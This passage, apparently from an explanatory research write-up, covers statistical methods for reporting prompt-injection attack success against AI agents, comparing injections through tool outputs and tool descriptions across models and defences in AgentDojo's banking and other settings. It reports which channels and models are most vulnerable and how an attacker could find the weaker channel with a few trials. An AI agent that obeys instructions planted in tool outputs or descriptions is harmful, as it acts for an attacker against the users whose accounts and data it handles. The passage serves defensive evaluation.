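where *s* is the standard error of each rate and ρ is the correlation between the two measured rates. With no correlation this is 4.1 points. If attacks tend to succeed on the same tasks through both channels, both measured rates tend to err in the same direction and the bias is smaller, about 2.9 points for a correlation of 0.5.

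The bias shrinks quickly when one channel really is more dangerous, because chance then rarely changes which rate is higher. With 45 attempts per channel and no correlation, the bias is about 0.9 points for a true difference of 10 points and 0.1 for a difference of 20. The bias grows with the number of channels. The highest observed rate among five equally dangerous channels would be about 8.5 points too high on average, so a team that tests more channels could report a higher worst-channel rate for a system that is no less secure.

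Chance could therefore explain much of the gain for typical models in the 13-model study, including GPT-4o. It is unlikely to explain the gain for Mistral-Small in the workspace, where 0 of 70 attacks succeeded through outputs and 16 of 70 succeeded through descriptions.

### Can a tester predict the more dangerous channel?

One way to avoid the bias is to choose the channel with one set of results and measure its success rate with another. Sakib and colleagues split the results by setting. To choose a channel for attacking a model in the bank, for example, they averaged each channel's success rates against that model in Slack, travel and the workspace, picked the channel with the higher average, and then looked up its success rate in the bank. They repeated this for each model and setting.

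The method chose the more dangerous channel in 76.9% of the 52 cases, a modest improvement on the 65% that always choosing tool outputs would have achieved (counting ties as correct). Its success rate was 44.0%, which is 6.6 points higher than that of tool outputs before rounding. Resampling models gives a 95% interval of −1.5 to 18.2 points for this gain. Unlike the gain in the worst-channel rate, this gain can be negative, so an interval that includes zero means the method may be no better than always choosing tool outputs.

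The published rates show where the gain comes from:

| Model | Gain over always using tool outputs |
|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | +65.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | +29.4 points |
| Ministral-3B | +3.1 points |
| Eight other models | 0 |
| Mistral-Small | −6.3 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −6.5 points |

Qwen3-32B is more vulnerable through descriptions in the bank and the workspace, and through outputs in Slack and travel. For all four settings, the method picked the wrong channel when it used results from the other three. Across the 11 models other than Gemini and GPT-5.4, an attacker would have done slightly better by always using tool outputs than by following this method. Results from other settings can therefore reveal a strong and consistent weakness, but they are a poor guide for models whose rates for the two channels are close.

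The model's developer is an even weaker guide. When Sakib and colleagues chose each model's channel using only results from other developers' models, the success rate was 30.5%, lower than with tool outputs alone. An attacker who tried five task pairs through both channels, then used the more successful channel for the remaining tasks, would have reached 44.1%. Keeping test results secret would therefore give a defender little protection against an attacker who can run a few trials.

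### Defences need results for each channel too

Sakib and colleagues also tested defences on three models. One defence repeats the user's request in the agent's context to keep the model's attention on it. Another, the tool filter, inspects tool descriptions before they reach the model.

| Defence | Tool output | Tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% |
| Tool filter | 0% | 0% |

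A vendor that tested only tool outputs could truthfully advertise an attack success rate of 10.4% for the first defence, while an attacker who used tool descriptions would succeed more than half the time. The average of the two rates, 32.5%, is far from both. The first version of the paper reports a similar gap for spotlighting, which puts markers around tool outputs so that the model can recognise them as data. Attacks on that defence succeeded 17.9% of the time through outputs and 54.1% through descriptions. Both defences act mainly on text that arrives while the agent is running, but tool descriptions reach the model in its list of tools.

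The tool filter stops the attack in both channels, but the share of user tasks the agent completes falls from 64.6% to 27.1%. An agent that did nothing would also have an attack success rate of zero, so the rate is hard to interpret without the share of completed tasks. Losing more than half of its useful work might be acceptable for an agent that can move money, but probably not for one that only summarises public web pages.

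Results with a defence also need a row without one, for the same models and tasks. The defence's effect in each channel is the difference between the two rows. If a defence lowers attack success from 50% to 10% through outputs and from 60% to 55% through descriptions, its effect is 40 percentage points in the first channel and 5 in the second. The 35-point difference between those effects is the interaction between defence and channel.

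### A worked report

Suppose a bank wants to choose between three of the models in the study: GPT-5.4, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-Flash. Sakib and colleagues ran the same 144 task pairs on each of them through both channels in AgentDojo's banking setting, so the design is balanced. A useful report would start with the counts:

| Successes / attempts | Tool output | Tool description | Change (95% interval) |
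|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 / 144 (0%) | 26 / 144 (18.1%) | +18.1 points (11.8 to 24.3) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63 / 144 (43.8%) | 15 / 144 (10.4%) | −33.3 points (−42.8 to −23.8) |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 41 / 144 (28.5%) | 59 / 144 (41.0%) | +12.5 points (1.6 to 23.4) |

The report should explain how successful attacks were counted. Sakib and colleagues corrected three of the programs that check for successful attacks in the bank because those programs missed cases where the agent reached the attacker's goal by a different route.

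The next step is to subtract one model's change from the other's. The result, called an interaction contrast, is zero if moving the attack to another channel has the same effect on both models in percentage points, though it may not be zero on another scale.

| Interaction contrast | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 minus Llama | +51.4 points | 40.0 to 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash minus Llama | +45.8 points | 31.4 to 60.3 |
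| GPT-5.4 minus Qwen3.5-Flash | +5.6 points | −7.0 to 18.1 |

Llama clearly responds differently from the other two models, but the data don't show whether GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-Flash differ. These intervals treat all attempts as independent, although the attempts share nine injection tasks and 16 user tasks. Resampling those tasks would be better, but it requires the individual results. Even if it doubled the width of every interval, the intervals for the two contrasts with Llama would still exclude zero.

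Each model's worst-channel rate comes next, along with the name of the channel: 18.1% for GPT-5.4 (descriptions), 43.8% for Llama (outputs) and 41.0% for Qwen3.5-Flash (descriptions). Taking the maximum introduces negligible bias here because each model's two rates are far enough apart.

The bank can choose a model according to what an attacker could reach. If it writes all its own tools and outsiders can only influence what those tools return, GPT-5.4 is the best of the three, since none of the 144 attacks on it through tool outputs succeeded. If the agent uses tools from outside developers, GPT-5.4 also has the lowest attack success rate when each model is judged on its worst channel. If the bank could reliably remove instructions from tool outputs but not from tool descriptions, Llama might be the better choice, because attacks through descriptions succeeded 10.4% of the time against Llama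 and 18.1% against GPT-5.4, although the interval for that difference just includes zero. These results come from one attack text, so a bank would want to test others before relying on them.

The variance shares come last, with every attempt weighted equally:

| Term | Share of variance in single attempts |
|---|---|
| Model | 6.4% |
| Channel | 0.01% |
| Interaction | 7.4% |
| Residual | 86.2% |

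The channel's share is almost zero, although switching the attack channel changes every model's success rate by at least 12 points. Adding Gemini-3-Flash to the comparison would raise the channel's share to 3.7% and the interaction's to 17.3%, but it wouldn't change the counts for the other three models or the bank's choice among them.

The same order is useful for reading a system card, the document in which a developer reports tests of a new model. If the card gives a single rate for prompt injection, a reader needs to find out which channel it covers, how many attempts it includes and whether any defence was switched on. Without that information, the reader can't compare the rate with another developer's.
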